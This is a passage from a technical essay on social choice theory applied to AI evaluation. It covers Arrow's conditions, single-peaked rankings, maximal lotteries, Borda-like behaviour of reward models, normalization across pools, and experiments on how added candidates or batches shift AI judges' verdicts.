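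Pass-or-fail judges avoid part of this difficulty, because each has only one gap, the one between pass and fail. Counting passes gives a consistent, pool-independent ranking as long as each judge keeps the same pass mark when the pool changes. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) covers judges who evaluate gambles by their expected value, each on a private scale. It shows that if the rule must treat these judges equally, Arrow's conditions are compatible only when every judge sorts the candidates into two classes, and the rule is then to count approvals. However, a pass counts the same whether an answer barely meets the standard or far exceeds it.

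### Judges who disagree in an orderly way

Pairwise majority puts A above B when more judges prefer A to B than B to A. A third candidate never affects that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, including the one in the proof that produces a cycle. If the judges' rankings never produce a cycle, a developer may need only majority voting.

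The best-known safe pattern is single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if all the candidates can be placed on one line so that each judge likes candidates less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. The judges may have different favourites, but they must share the line. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that an odd number of judges with single-peaked rankings always gives a consistent majority ranking. The winner is the favourite of the middle judge, when the judges are ordered by where their favourites lie on the line. The middle judge and all the judges after it in that order prefer this candidate to any candidate on its left, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to candidates on its right.

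Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for this pattern in a language-model benchmark, treating each metric as a judge and each model as a candidate. On questions about human aging, they compared three OpenAI models on accuracy, running time and length of output. Each metric favoured a different model:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
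| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

All three rankings fit a line running from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. GPT-4-0613 is therefore the majority winner, beating each rival on two of the three metrics.

The benchmark was HELM MMLU, which tests models on 57 school and professional subjects. Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings, or 40.9%. The rate was 99.0% when the metrics all measured accuracy and 33.1% when they included time or length. The 99.0% rate is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy metrics were variants of one check, differing in how exactly an output had to match the right answer. Judges that measure different qualities are more like the sets of metrics that included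 time or length.

Single-peakedness is sufficient for a consistent majority ranking but not necessary. Gordienko and colleagues looked at one subject at a time and found that pairwise majority was consistent in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the figure was 80.84%. These rates come from small sets of models, and larger sets were less likely to be single-peaked. The researchers also searched the benchmark for cycles among any three models and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

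Results on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, were more mixed. Only four of 80 datasets met one of the sufficient conditions tested, although 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, the full ranking contained a cycle, but one model still beat all the others. A single winner is enough for best-of-n selection, but not for training on the full ranking.

Adding a candidate can destroy a single-peaked pattern, although deleting candidates can't. The majority comparisons between the old candidates stay the same, but the new candidate may beat the old winner and lose to another candidate, leaving no overall winner. In that case, Gordienko and colleagues recommend taking the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, then choosing within it by whatever matters most for the application. With only two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so pairwise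 majority could not have separated A and B in the A-to-E example, whatever other candidates were in the pool.

### Choosing by lottery

With one judge per row, the table in Arrow's proof gives no reason to favour any of the three candidates. A rule can respect that by picking each with probability one third. Maximal lotteries extend this idea to every set of rankings. Let margin(x, y) be the number of judges who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

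sum over all x and y of p(x) · q(y) · margin(x, y) ≥ 0

If we draw one candidate from a maximal lottery p and one from any other lottery q, p's candidate has an average margin of at least zero over q's. When one candidate beats all the others by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. It spreads probability over several candidates only when there is a cycle or a tie.

Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates rank four budget proposals, here called P, Q, R and S.

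| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | P | Q | R | S |
| 20 | Q | P | R | S |
| 45 | R | P | S | Q |
| 10 | S | Q | R | P |

P beats Q by a margin of 40, Q beats R by 10, and R beats P by 10. In a three-way cycle, a maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so P and Q get 1/6 each and R gets 2/3. S gets zero, and withdrawing it leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In general, a maximal lottery remains maximal when candidates it never picks leave the pool. The choice condition therefore holds for maximal lotteries, although it fails for many rules that name a single winner.

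Brandl and Brandt also prove a kind of converse to Arrow's theorem. Suppose each judge prefers whichever lottery is more likely to return the better candidate, and the collective preference between lotteries may contain cycles. Then exactly one rule satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions and treats the judges equally, and the most preferred options under that rule are the maximal lotteries.

The protection does not cover candidates that the lottery sometimes picks. If P withdraws, the remaining three form a new cycle, in which Q beats R by 10, R beats S by 80, and S beats Q by 10. The probabilities become 0.8 for Q and 0.1 each for R and S. Before P withdrew, R was four times as likely as Q. Now Q is eight times as likely as R, although no delegate has changed their mind. A developer who used these probabilities as a ranking or a reward would see Q and R switch order.

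In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose maximal lotteries as a target for training language models and test the idea in training experiments. They illustrate its appeal with the same five-voter pattern that Holliday and Pacuit used against Borda count, in which adding a losing candidate stops the majority's favourite from winning. A maximal lottery always chooses the majority's favourite, with or without the added candidate. In a cycle, though, it may return different answers when run twice on the same rankings, which is awkward for a developer who has to explain a decision. With only two judges, it cannot choose between candidates they disagree about, because the margin is zero.

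### Protection against clones only

A developer who can't have full pool independence might settle for protection against near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), a paper on rating AI models, traces this weaker requirement to Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 independence-of-clones criterion. Clones are candidates that every judge ranks next to each other. Adding or removing clones of a candidate must not change whether the winner comes from that group. If the winner comes from outside the group, the same candidate must still win.

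Because the definition uses only rankings, clones can have very different scores. In the A-to-E example, judge 1's order was A, C, B, E, D and judge 2's was B, E, D, A, C. B, E and D sit together in both rankings, so they count as clones, even though judge 1 gave B a 6 and D a 0. Under a clone-independent rule that respects unanimity, adding D and E would not have changed the winner from A to B. Adding a candidate that one judge ranks next to B and the other ranks elsewhere could still change the winner.

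Borda count fails the criterion, as that example shows. Adding exact copies doesn't change min-max normalized scores, but it can change z-scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

Their survey describes a fix for reward models by the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and co-authors. It requires that a sufficiently close copy of an answer receive nearly the same reward as the original, and that adding the copy change the other answers' rewards arbitrarily little. Standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet this requirement. The fix represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. It weights each answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer, and it counts each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers'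 weights. Ten paraphrases therefore share roughly the weight that a single answer would have had.

The proof assumes that preferences change gradually between nearby points. The developer also has to decide which candidates count as similar. Two programs that differ by one character may be very close together in most representations, even though one works and the other crashes.

### Reward models and the choice of comparisons

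The theorem linking Bradley–Terry training to Borda count also applies to pooled judgments. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove it for comparisons affected by hidden context, their term for anything that influences the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. If a developer pools comparisons from several judges without recording which judge made each one, the judge's identity is hidden context.

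The proof first shows that, at the reward model's best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the predicted rate were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the model's scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

An answer's average win rate depends on which rivals it faces. The theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, while Halpern and colleagues allow some answers to appear more often than others. The A-to-E example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the two judges supply equal numbers of comparisons among the five answers. Both judges prefer A to C, but they split over B and C. Both prefer B to D and to E, but they split over A against each of those. Working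 out the average win rates gives

A's rate − B's rate = ½ · (C's share − D's share − E's share)

where a share is how often an answer turns up as the rival in a comparison. The reward model scores A above B exactly when C turns up more often than D and E together. The developer can therefore reverse the order by changing which answers go out for comparison, without changing anybody's opinion of any of them.

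After training, the reward model usually scores each answer alone, so a fixed weighted sum that includes its score is still pool-independent. But retraining the model on different comparisons can change the order of the answers, just as refitting weights to different past data can.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of answers that a judge scores lower than it, averaged over the judges. Borda count is thus another way to normalize scores within a pool, using percentiles instead of the range or standard deviation. It discards the size of extreme preferences. In their example, an assistant advises students on college applications. Most of the students are too well-off to need a grant for low-income students and slightly prefer answers that leave it out, while a minority badly needs to know about it. Mentioning the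 grant gives the higher average benefit, but Borda count favours leaving it out.

The two methods agree when the hidden differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, though, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank the answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

The researchers also trained reward models on a public dataset that compares some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This fits the theory, but many other ways of mixing the two judgments would also have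 produced a rate between the other two, so the result is weak evidence for Borda count in particular.

Two common features of real training weaken the link further. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which in the ideal case replaces Borda count with Copeland's count of majority wins. Real reward models also use the same parameters to score every answer, and a proof in the survey shows that this can make a model rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Such a model fails Arrow's unanimity condition as well as the independence condition.

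### The case for letting the pool matter

Some economists think that the independence conditions are too strong. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the difficulty of telling whether one person cares more about a choice than another does. If the only evidence is what people prefer, we can infer how strongly someone prefers X to Y only from how they compare X and Y with other options. A rule that leaves out those other options therefore can't take the strength of preferences into account.

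Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with a story from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer X to Y because X gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers Y because only Y would cure the child's fatal illness. Majority voting picks X. To see from the children's preferences how unequal these stakes are, we have to consider other outcomes, such as one where a different child dies.

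The story is a strong objection to using rankings alone, but a weaker one to a fixed sum, whose scores can already show how large each gap is.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the strength of preferences count, and show that exactly one rule remains. They call it relative utilitarianism. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the results. This is min-max normalization, the rule that let D overturn A's win, but their argument for it is meant for a pool far larger than four or five sampled answers. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), a paper on measuring social welfare, points out that they assume a set broad enough to include the best and worst options each person could face. It adds that Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or deleting inferior options could change the result of such a normalization.

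Peitler and Schlag observe that Arrow assumed pool independence without listing it, alongside a condition that preferences over options outside the pool must not matter. Weakening either one makes aggregation possible. Weakening pool independence leads to normalization over the current pool, while weakening the other condition leads to normalization over a fixed set of all possible options, which keeps pool independence. For a developer, the fixed-set version is a fixed weighted sum whose scales come from the best and worst answers each judge could be expected to see.

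Both theorems assume that the combined scores rank gambles by expected value, so the rule must be a weighted sum of the judges' scores. The weights follow from a pool with one answer for each judge, which that judge scores highest and all the others score lowest. If the rule treats the judges equally and ignores the answers' labels, these answers must tie. They tie only if the weights make the gap between the highest and lowest scores the same for every judge.

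For the within-pool version, Peitler and Schlag require that adding an answer make no difference if each judge's score for it falls within that judge's existing range. This limited form of pool independence would protect a developer from the effect of a mediocre new answer, but not from that of D.

They justify accepting the remaining dependence with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but not when there is only one. This makes sense because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. As with Saaty's hats, the evaluation of the option itself has changed, so the example gives little support for renormalizing scores that have stayed the same.

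#### Equal say and variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for dividing by the spread, but they tentatively prefer the variance to the range. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, so the theories correspond to the judges. They want to give each theory equal influence and try two ways of making that idea precise. Normalizing the variance, which has the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation, follows from reasonable assumptions under both approaches, while normalizing the range does so under only one.

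*Statistical normalization methods* prefers broad methods, which use all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely they are, to narrow methods, which normalize over the options in a single decision. It therefore doesn't recommend the z-score calculation from the A-to-E example, which is narrow. It prefers broad methods partly because every narrow method can produce cycles across decisions. Suppose three equally weighted judges have the rankings from Arrow's proof. In a pool of two answers, min-max and z-scores turn each judge's opinion into a vote of fixed size, whatever the gap between the scores, so the majority wins. The developer would then pick A over B in one pool, B over C in another, and C over A in a third.

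The impossibility also applies to variance normalization. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post that grew out of work with the same three philosophers, remarks that no normalization can respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and be independent of irrelevant alternatives. A broad normalization still depends on options other than A and B, but they come from a reference set that stays the same when today's pool changes. In practice, a developer would measure each judge's standard deviation once, in advance, and use it to set fixed weights for summing the judges' scores.

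### Dog, cat, feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a third condition, due to Duncan Luce, which requires the ratio between how often people choose two options to stay the same when a third option appears. The paper argues that reward models wrongly assume this condition for text. This seems like the opposite of the earlier complaint only because the conditions share a name.

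Suppose half of a population loves dogs and half loves cats. If they choose between the words "dog" and "cat", each word gets half the choices. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" goes from 1:1 to 2:1. Luce's condition requires that ratio to stay at 1:1, which would make all three shares 1/3, so some dog lovers would have to switch to a word for cats.

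Pool independence can hold even when Luce's condition fails, because the scores can stay the same while the shares of first choices change. If the two groups are judges, each giving 1 to words for its favourite animal and 0 to the rest, then a fixed sum with equal weights gives "dog" and "cat" a total of 1 each, both before and after "feline" is added. A rule that counts only first choices, however, is pool-dependent, because adding "feline" moves "dog" from a tie into the lead.

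The confusion becomes harmful when a developer trains a reward model on choices from longer lists. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people like two equivalent answers and 40% like a third. When people choose among all three, the first two get 30% of the choices each and the third gets 40%. A reward model built on Luce's condition gives the third answer the highest reward because people chose it most often. If people had compared the answers in pairs, the model would have given each of the first two a higher reward than the third.

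The researchers reproduced the effect with answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose its own answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each training question instead showed one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy fell because the three similar GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, leaving each with about 23%, less than the 30% that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. Pairwise comparisons prevent this vote-splitting, but the resulting reward model still depends, through its Borda scores, on which pairs the developer chose.

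## Why the winner can change as more candidates are sampled

If a developer goes from sampling 4 answers per question to sampling 64, the winner will nearly always change, usually because one of the 60 new answers is better than the first four. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) calculates the size of the improvement when one score decides the winner. On average, the best of n answers scores higher than a fraction n/(n + 1) of all the answers the generator (the model writing the answers) might produce. That puts it at the 80th percentile with 4 answers and at about the 98th with 64.

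The larger pool may also reverse the order of two of the original four answers, but such reversals have little effect on how often the winner changes. If the answers are independent samples and the rule treats them all alike, each of the 64 is equally likely to win, so one of the original four wins only one time in 16. Under a fixed weighted sum, which never reorders the original four, the winner therefore changes 93.8% of the time. A rule that shuffled the original four at random would raise the figure only to 98.4%.

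### A test with nested pools

To isolate reversals, a developer can generate 64 answers and have each judge score every answer once, without seeing the other answers. The developer stores the scores and applies the combining rule first to four of the answers, then to all 64. The four answers form six pairs, and any pair that changes order is a reversal, wherever the other 60 answers rank.

The test requires little beyond the original scoring, because the developer can draw thousands of different sets of four from the same 64 answers and average the results. The developer should also test a fixed weighted sum as a control, since it cannot produce reversals. If reversals appear, either a judge has rescored an answer or the code has a bug.

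If all the judges prefer one candidate to another, adding candidates can't reverse that order under z-scores, min-max or Borda count, so a panel that mostly agrees will have a low reversal rate under any of these rules. The rate among pairs the judges disagree on is more informative. Ties need a separate count, because with two judges, candidates often tie under Borda count in a small pool but rarely in a large one.

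### What z-scores settle on

As the pool grows, the standard deviation of a judge's scores within it approaches the standard deviation over all the responses the generator might give to that prompt. The number of points from one judge needed to offset one point from another therefore stabilizes, and the rule behaves more and more like a fixed weighted sum.

In a small pool, the estimate is poor. If a judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation measured from n answers has a relative error of about

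1 / √(2(n − 1))

which is 35% with 5 answers and 9% with 65. The exchange rate is a ratio of two such estimates. If the judges' scores are independent, its relative error is about 1/√(n − 1), or 50% with 5 answers and 12% with 65. Judges who tend to agree do better, because their spreads rise and fall together.

For two independent judges with normally distributed scores, this error would reverse about 15% of disputed pairs in a pool of 5 answers, compared with their order in an unlimited pool. With 65 answers, it would reverse about 3%. The reversed pairs are mostly close calls, in which the two judges' preferences nearly cancel.

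When a judge's scores include rare extreme values, it takes more candidates to estimate their standard deviation accurately. For a pass-or-fail judge that fails 5% of answers, the relative error in the standard deviation is about 26% with 65 answers, nearly three times the figure for normally distributed scores. With 5 answers, 77% of pools contain no failure, so the standard deviation is zero and the developer needs a special rule to avoid dividing by it.

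Even with an unlimited pool, the winner still depends on the other answers, though now through the generator's overall distribution of answers rather than the particular ones sampled. In the A-to-E example, judge 1 put A ahead by 3 points and judge 2 put B ahead by 2. Suppose the generator's correctness is erratic, so that judge 1's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and judge 2's have one of 1. A's lead is then 1 standard deviation and B's is 2, so B wins. Now suppose the developer trains the generator until nearly all its answers are correct, and judge 1's standard deviation falls to 0.5. A's lead grows to 6 standard deviations while B's stays at 2, so A wins. A larger pool would not prevent this reversal, because it comes from the change in the generator and not from sampling error.

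The same thing happens between prompts. Small differences in correctness count for a lot on an easy question, where almost every answer is correct, but for little on a hard one.

### Borda count in a large pool

Under Borda count, a judge's influence on the order of A and B depends on m, the number of candidates the judge ranks between them. As the number of candidates n grows, m divided by n − 1 approaches the share of the generator's output that the judge would rank between A and B. An answer's points from one judge, divided by n − 1, likewise approach its percentile under that judge. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as this limit.

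The leader in a small pool can differ from the long-run winner. Suppose judge 1 prefers A and would place 30% of the generator's output between A and B, while judge 2 prefers B and would place 20% between them, so A should win in the long run. If the two judges' placements of any other answer are independent, A leads 42% of the time in a pool of five, B leads 21% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. In a pool of 65, B still leads about 8% of the time.

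These figures assume that every judge ranks the whole pool. Developers often collect only a sample of pairwise comparisons, which adds another source of error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a bound on it. In their model, n users each compare d pairs drawn from a fixed set of m alternatives, and μ is the probability of drawing the rarest alternative. With probability at least 1 − δ, provided δ is not too small, every measured Borda score is within a constant factor times

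√( log(m/δ) / (n · min(1, d·μ²)) ) + m · log(m/δ) / (n·μ)

of its limit. For a fixed set of alternatives, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many users.

In this bound, n is the number of users. The bound implies that a larger pool needs many more comparisons, although it doesn't describe what happens as answers are added. If all m answers are equally likely to come up, μ is 1/m. With one comparison per user, n must then grow a little faster than m² to keep the same guarantee. Going from 4 answers to 64 would take at least 256 times as many comparisons. The bound is a worst case, so a real panel may need fewer, but a developer who samples more answers without collecting more comparisons may get a noisier ranking.

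The limit itself depends on which rivals are sampled. One of the proofs by Gölz and colleagues uses three alternatives to show how severe this dependence can be. As a numerical example, suppose 97% of people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. When someone compares two alternatives, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that they pick the first, with the difference in value multiplied by 5. The average value of X is 0.194 and that of Y is 0.03, and X beats Y 71% of the time.

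Against Z, however, Y wins 3.6% of comparisons and X wins 3.2%, because Y's few supporters choose it almost every time. If Z makes up more than about 98% of the rivals, Y has a higher Borda score than X. This could happen if a generator learns to write Z-like answers almost every time. Z still comes first, so this change in order matters only if the developer uses the rest of the ranking or Z is unavailable.

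Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the Borda winner's value. Suppose people would choose something they value at 0 over something they value at 1 only 1% of the time. By the paper's formula, with unlimited comparisons between independently drawn alternatives, the Borda winner is then worth at least 18% as much to the average person as the best alternative. This holds however many alternatives there are and however often each one comes up. So the mix of rivals can change the winner, but it can't make a nearly worthless alternative win when a very valuable one is available.

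### Why min-max need not settle

Min-max divides each judge's scores by a range that depends on only two answers, the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. If both judges use scales with fixed ends and the generator sometimes produces answers that score at those ends, the ranges stop growing as more candidates are sampled. A reward model's scale usually has no fixed ends, so larger samples keep turning up more extreme scores.

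Suppose judge 1's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and judge 2's follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers in the pool | Judge 1's expected range | Judge 2's expected range | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 5.02 | 0.20 |

The ratio is roughly the exchange rate, or how many of judge 1's points one of judge 2's points is worth. It falls by about a third as more candidates are sampled, so judge 2 loses about a third of its relative weight although neither judge has changed. If judge 1 prefers A by 0.25 points and judge 2 prefers B by 1 point, B wins before the fall and A wins after it.

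The drift continues as more answers are sampled. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the standard result that the expected maximum of K independent normal values grows in proportion to √(2 log K), which increases slowly but without limit. With a million answers, judge 2's expected range would be about 9.7, and its relative weight would have halved again.

Under min-max, the exchange rate between the judges' scores tends to move in one direction as the pool grows, giving less weight to the judge whose scores have longer tails. Error in z-scores, by contrast, mostly raises the rate in some pools and lowers it in others. If both judges' scores are normally distributed, their ranges grow together and the min-max rate settles. But if one judge occasionally gives an extreme score, a single answer can determine that judge's range, however large the pool is.

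A simple fix is to use percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum scores. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) maps each reward model's 5th percentile to 0 and its 95th to 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the distance between those percentiles approaches 3.29 standard deviations as more candidates are sampled. This limit still depends on the generator, as the z-score's does.

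### Best-of-n experiments with several judges

Several experiments combine judges and vary the number of candidates, but they measure the quality of the selected answer rather than counting reversals. That quality reflects both the benefit of having more answers and any harm from a shifting exchange rate between the judges' scores.

Afrin and Shihab ran the experiment closest to the nested-pool test. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. The pools held 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers, and each contained all the answers in the smaller ones. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining the scores, including the plain mean, the lowest score from any judge, and a mean with a penalty for disagreement. They set the judges' scales on separate data and fitted the learned parts of the rules on problems not used for testing.

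With all five judges and 32 answers, the plain mean picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The best rules reached 10.8%, a difference of one problem, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. No rule was reliably better or worse than the plain mean. However, the experiment could have detected only large differences, because the generator solved just 3% of the problems per attempt and only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to pick.

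None of the six rules rescales scores within the pool or uses Borda count, so the experiment can't show how much worse the results would have been with those methods. Afrin and Shihab warn that when judges use different scales, converting their scores to ranks does not by itself make it meaningful to add them. They recommend learning a common scale from held-out data instead.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, with 1 to 1,024 answers per question. With 100 answers, Weaver chose correctly 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. Taking the first answer gave 68.4%, and a plain average of ten highly rated reward models gave 69.1%, so choosing among 100 answers with the plain average added only 0.7 percentage points. Weaver weights each judge by its estimated accuracy, which may explain much of its advantage.

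The researchers also compared raw scores with yes-or-no votes, using three ways to convert scores into votes. One used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, one matched the expected share of correct answers, and one counted only the top 15% of scores as a yes. The methods differed modestly in selection accuracy over a range of sample sizes. The comparison used a model fitted to labelled answers, which can correct for differences in scale by itself, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a developer simply adds normalized scores.

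The number of samples also affects the ranking through Weaver's tuning, as an appendix to the paper explains. Weaver tunes itself on a small labelled set, and the contents of that set depend on how many answers the developer samples per question. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on the sample size. The usual shortcut for estimating accuracy assumes a fixed judge, so the researchers had to draw pools of each size repeatedly instead. A nested-pool test on Weaver could thus find reversals even if the final step were a fixed weighted sum. To separate the effect of the tuning from that of the final step, the developer would have to run the test once with the tuning frozen and once without.

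*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) varied the number of candidates, up to 16, and the number of judges. Each judge approves or rejects an answer, and the answer with the most approvals wins. An answer's approval count doesn't depend on the other candidates, so the extra candidates can't have caused reversals. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) used Borda count on rankings from eight responses to each question. Each response is a voter that ranks the possible answers, so on multiple-choice questions, sampling more responses adds voters but not candidates.

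*EvoLM* (2026) illustrates a drawback of avoiding reversals by adding raw scores, although it did not vary the number of candidates. It trained a model to write grading rubrics, using rewards from five small judges. Averaging the judges' scores produced rubrics that reached 37.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a grader picks out good answers, while the best of the other ways to combine the scores reached 46.2%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in the judges' calibration. A fixed sum passes the nested-pool test whether or not the judges' scales are comparable, so a developer also has to check that the answers it ranks first are good.

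## Experiments on AI judges and panels of judges

Many developers show a judge several answers at once, and the extra answers may change the judge's scores for A and B. This can change the winner even when the scores are combined with a fixed weighted sum. In the A-to-E example, A beats B by 14 to 13. If seeing D and E led judge 2 to give A 3.5 instead of 5, B would win by 13 to 12.5.

### One judge and a third option

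Psychologists have long known that a useless third option can sway people's choice between two others. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test for this decoy effect. The experimenter adds an option that is worse in every respect than one of the original two, but not than the other. People who show the effect then switch to the option that beats the decoy in every respect.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the same effect in two language models that chose between two job applicants. The models picked an applicant more often when a third was added who was worse than that applicant on both qualifications. The two models differed considerably, and both are now old.

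A newer and larger test found a shift in the other direction. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer requests, and the options were labels for what the customer wanted. The researchers first offered only the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

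Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds between the first two labels by about 0.2, enough to turn an even chance into 55 to 45. Run-to-run noise was only slightly smaller, at 0.15 to 0.17. A paraphrase of the wrong label shifted the log-odds by 0.43 to 0.52.

An added label that resembled the wrong label took probability from it, which helped the correct label. In the hiring study, the decoy instead helped the candidate it resembled. The results are compatible because Jev's added labels were only similar to an existing option, not worse than it in every respect.

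On the banking requests, Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases after most additions and in 15% after a paraphrase was added. These figures are upper limits on the rate of reversals, since the top choice can also change because of noise or because the paraphrase itself wins. Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical shift reached about 1.0 and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

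Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed almost all of the dependence, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. The list of labels apparently contains useful information about which distinctions matter. However, Jev sorts texts into categories, and a judge of competing answers may behave differently.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) tested judges on actual answers. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges (one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) picked the best of two or three answers. The main comparison used sets of three answers. Two stayed the same, one from a model S and one from an unrelated model T. The third came either from a close relative of S, such as another version or size, or from an unrelated model about as strong as that relative.

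Under Luce's condition, adding a third answer should not affect how often judges choose T relative to S. Adding the relative of S moved the log-odds towards T by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5. But this figure pools choices from all 200 prompts, and related models tend to do well on the same prompts. The relative therefore takes most of its votes on prompts where S would otherwise have won, which can shift the pooled odds towards T even if no judge's odds between the two change on any prompt. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

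The study therefore gives only weak evidence that a third answer changes how a judge evaluates the other two. It also measured shares of first choices, which can change even when the underlying scores don't, as the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" showed.

### The same item alone and in a batch

To save money, developers sometimes put many unrelated items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness, first alone and then in random batches of 25. Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. The model gave each of these four verdicts a probability of at least 85%.

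Moving the items to different batches changed 11–22% of the yes-or-no decisions on these two tasks. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4–8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions between batches. On star ratings for reviews, a much easier task, the five smaller models changed only 3–4%.

Most of the variation came from the order of the other items and the position of the item itself. A developer can average over both effects by repeating the batch in different orders. Xie and Alanwar did so with nine orders and took the majority verdict, but 52–60% of the changes between batches remained. This is partly because reordering doesn't change which items share the batch, a factor that accounted for 11–22% of the variation.

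The researchers also edited the models' output partway through a batch. Replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26% of decisions, and replacing only the model's own earlier verdicts changed 7–23%. A new item can therefore affect the next verdict through both its content and its grade.

Grading items alone gives verdicts that don't depend on the batch, but those verdicts are not always more accurate. When the verdict on an item alone differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they checked several grading criteria in one prompt. Neither study used rival answers to one question. Judges may compare rival answers directly, so the answers could have a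 larger effect on each other's verdicts.

### Cycles in pairwise judgments

A judge that compares answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The pool can then change the winner even with a single judge. Suppose a rule picks A from the three. If the developer deletes B, C wins because the judge prefers it to A. Whichever answer the rule picks, deleting the one it beats changes the winner in the same way. A judge that gives each answer one fixed score can't produce such a cycle.

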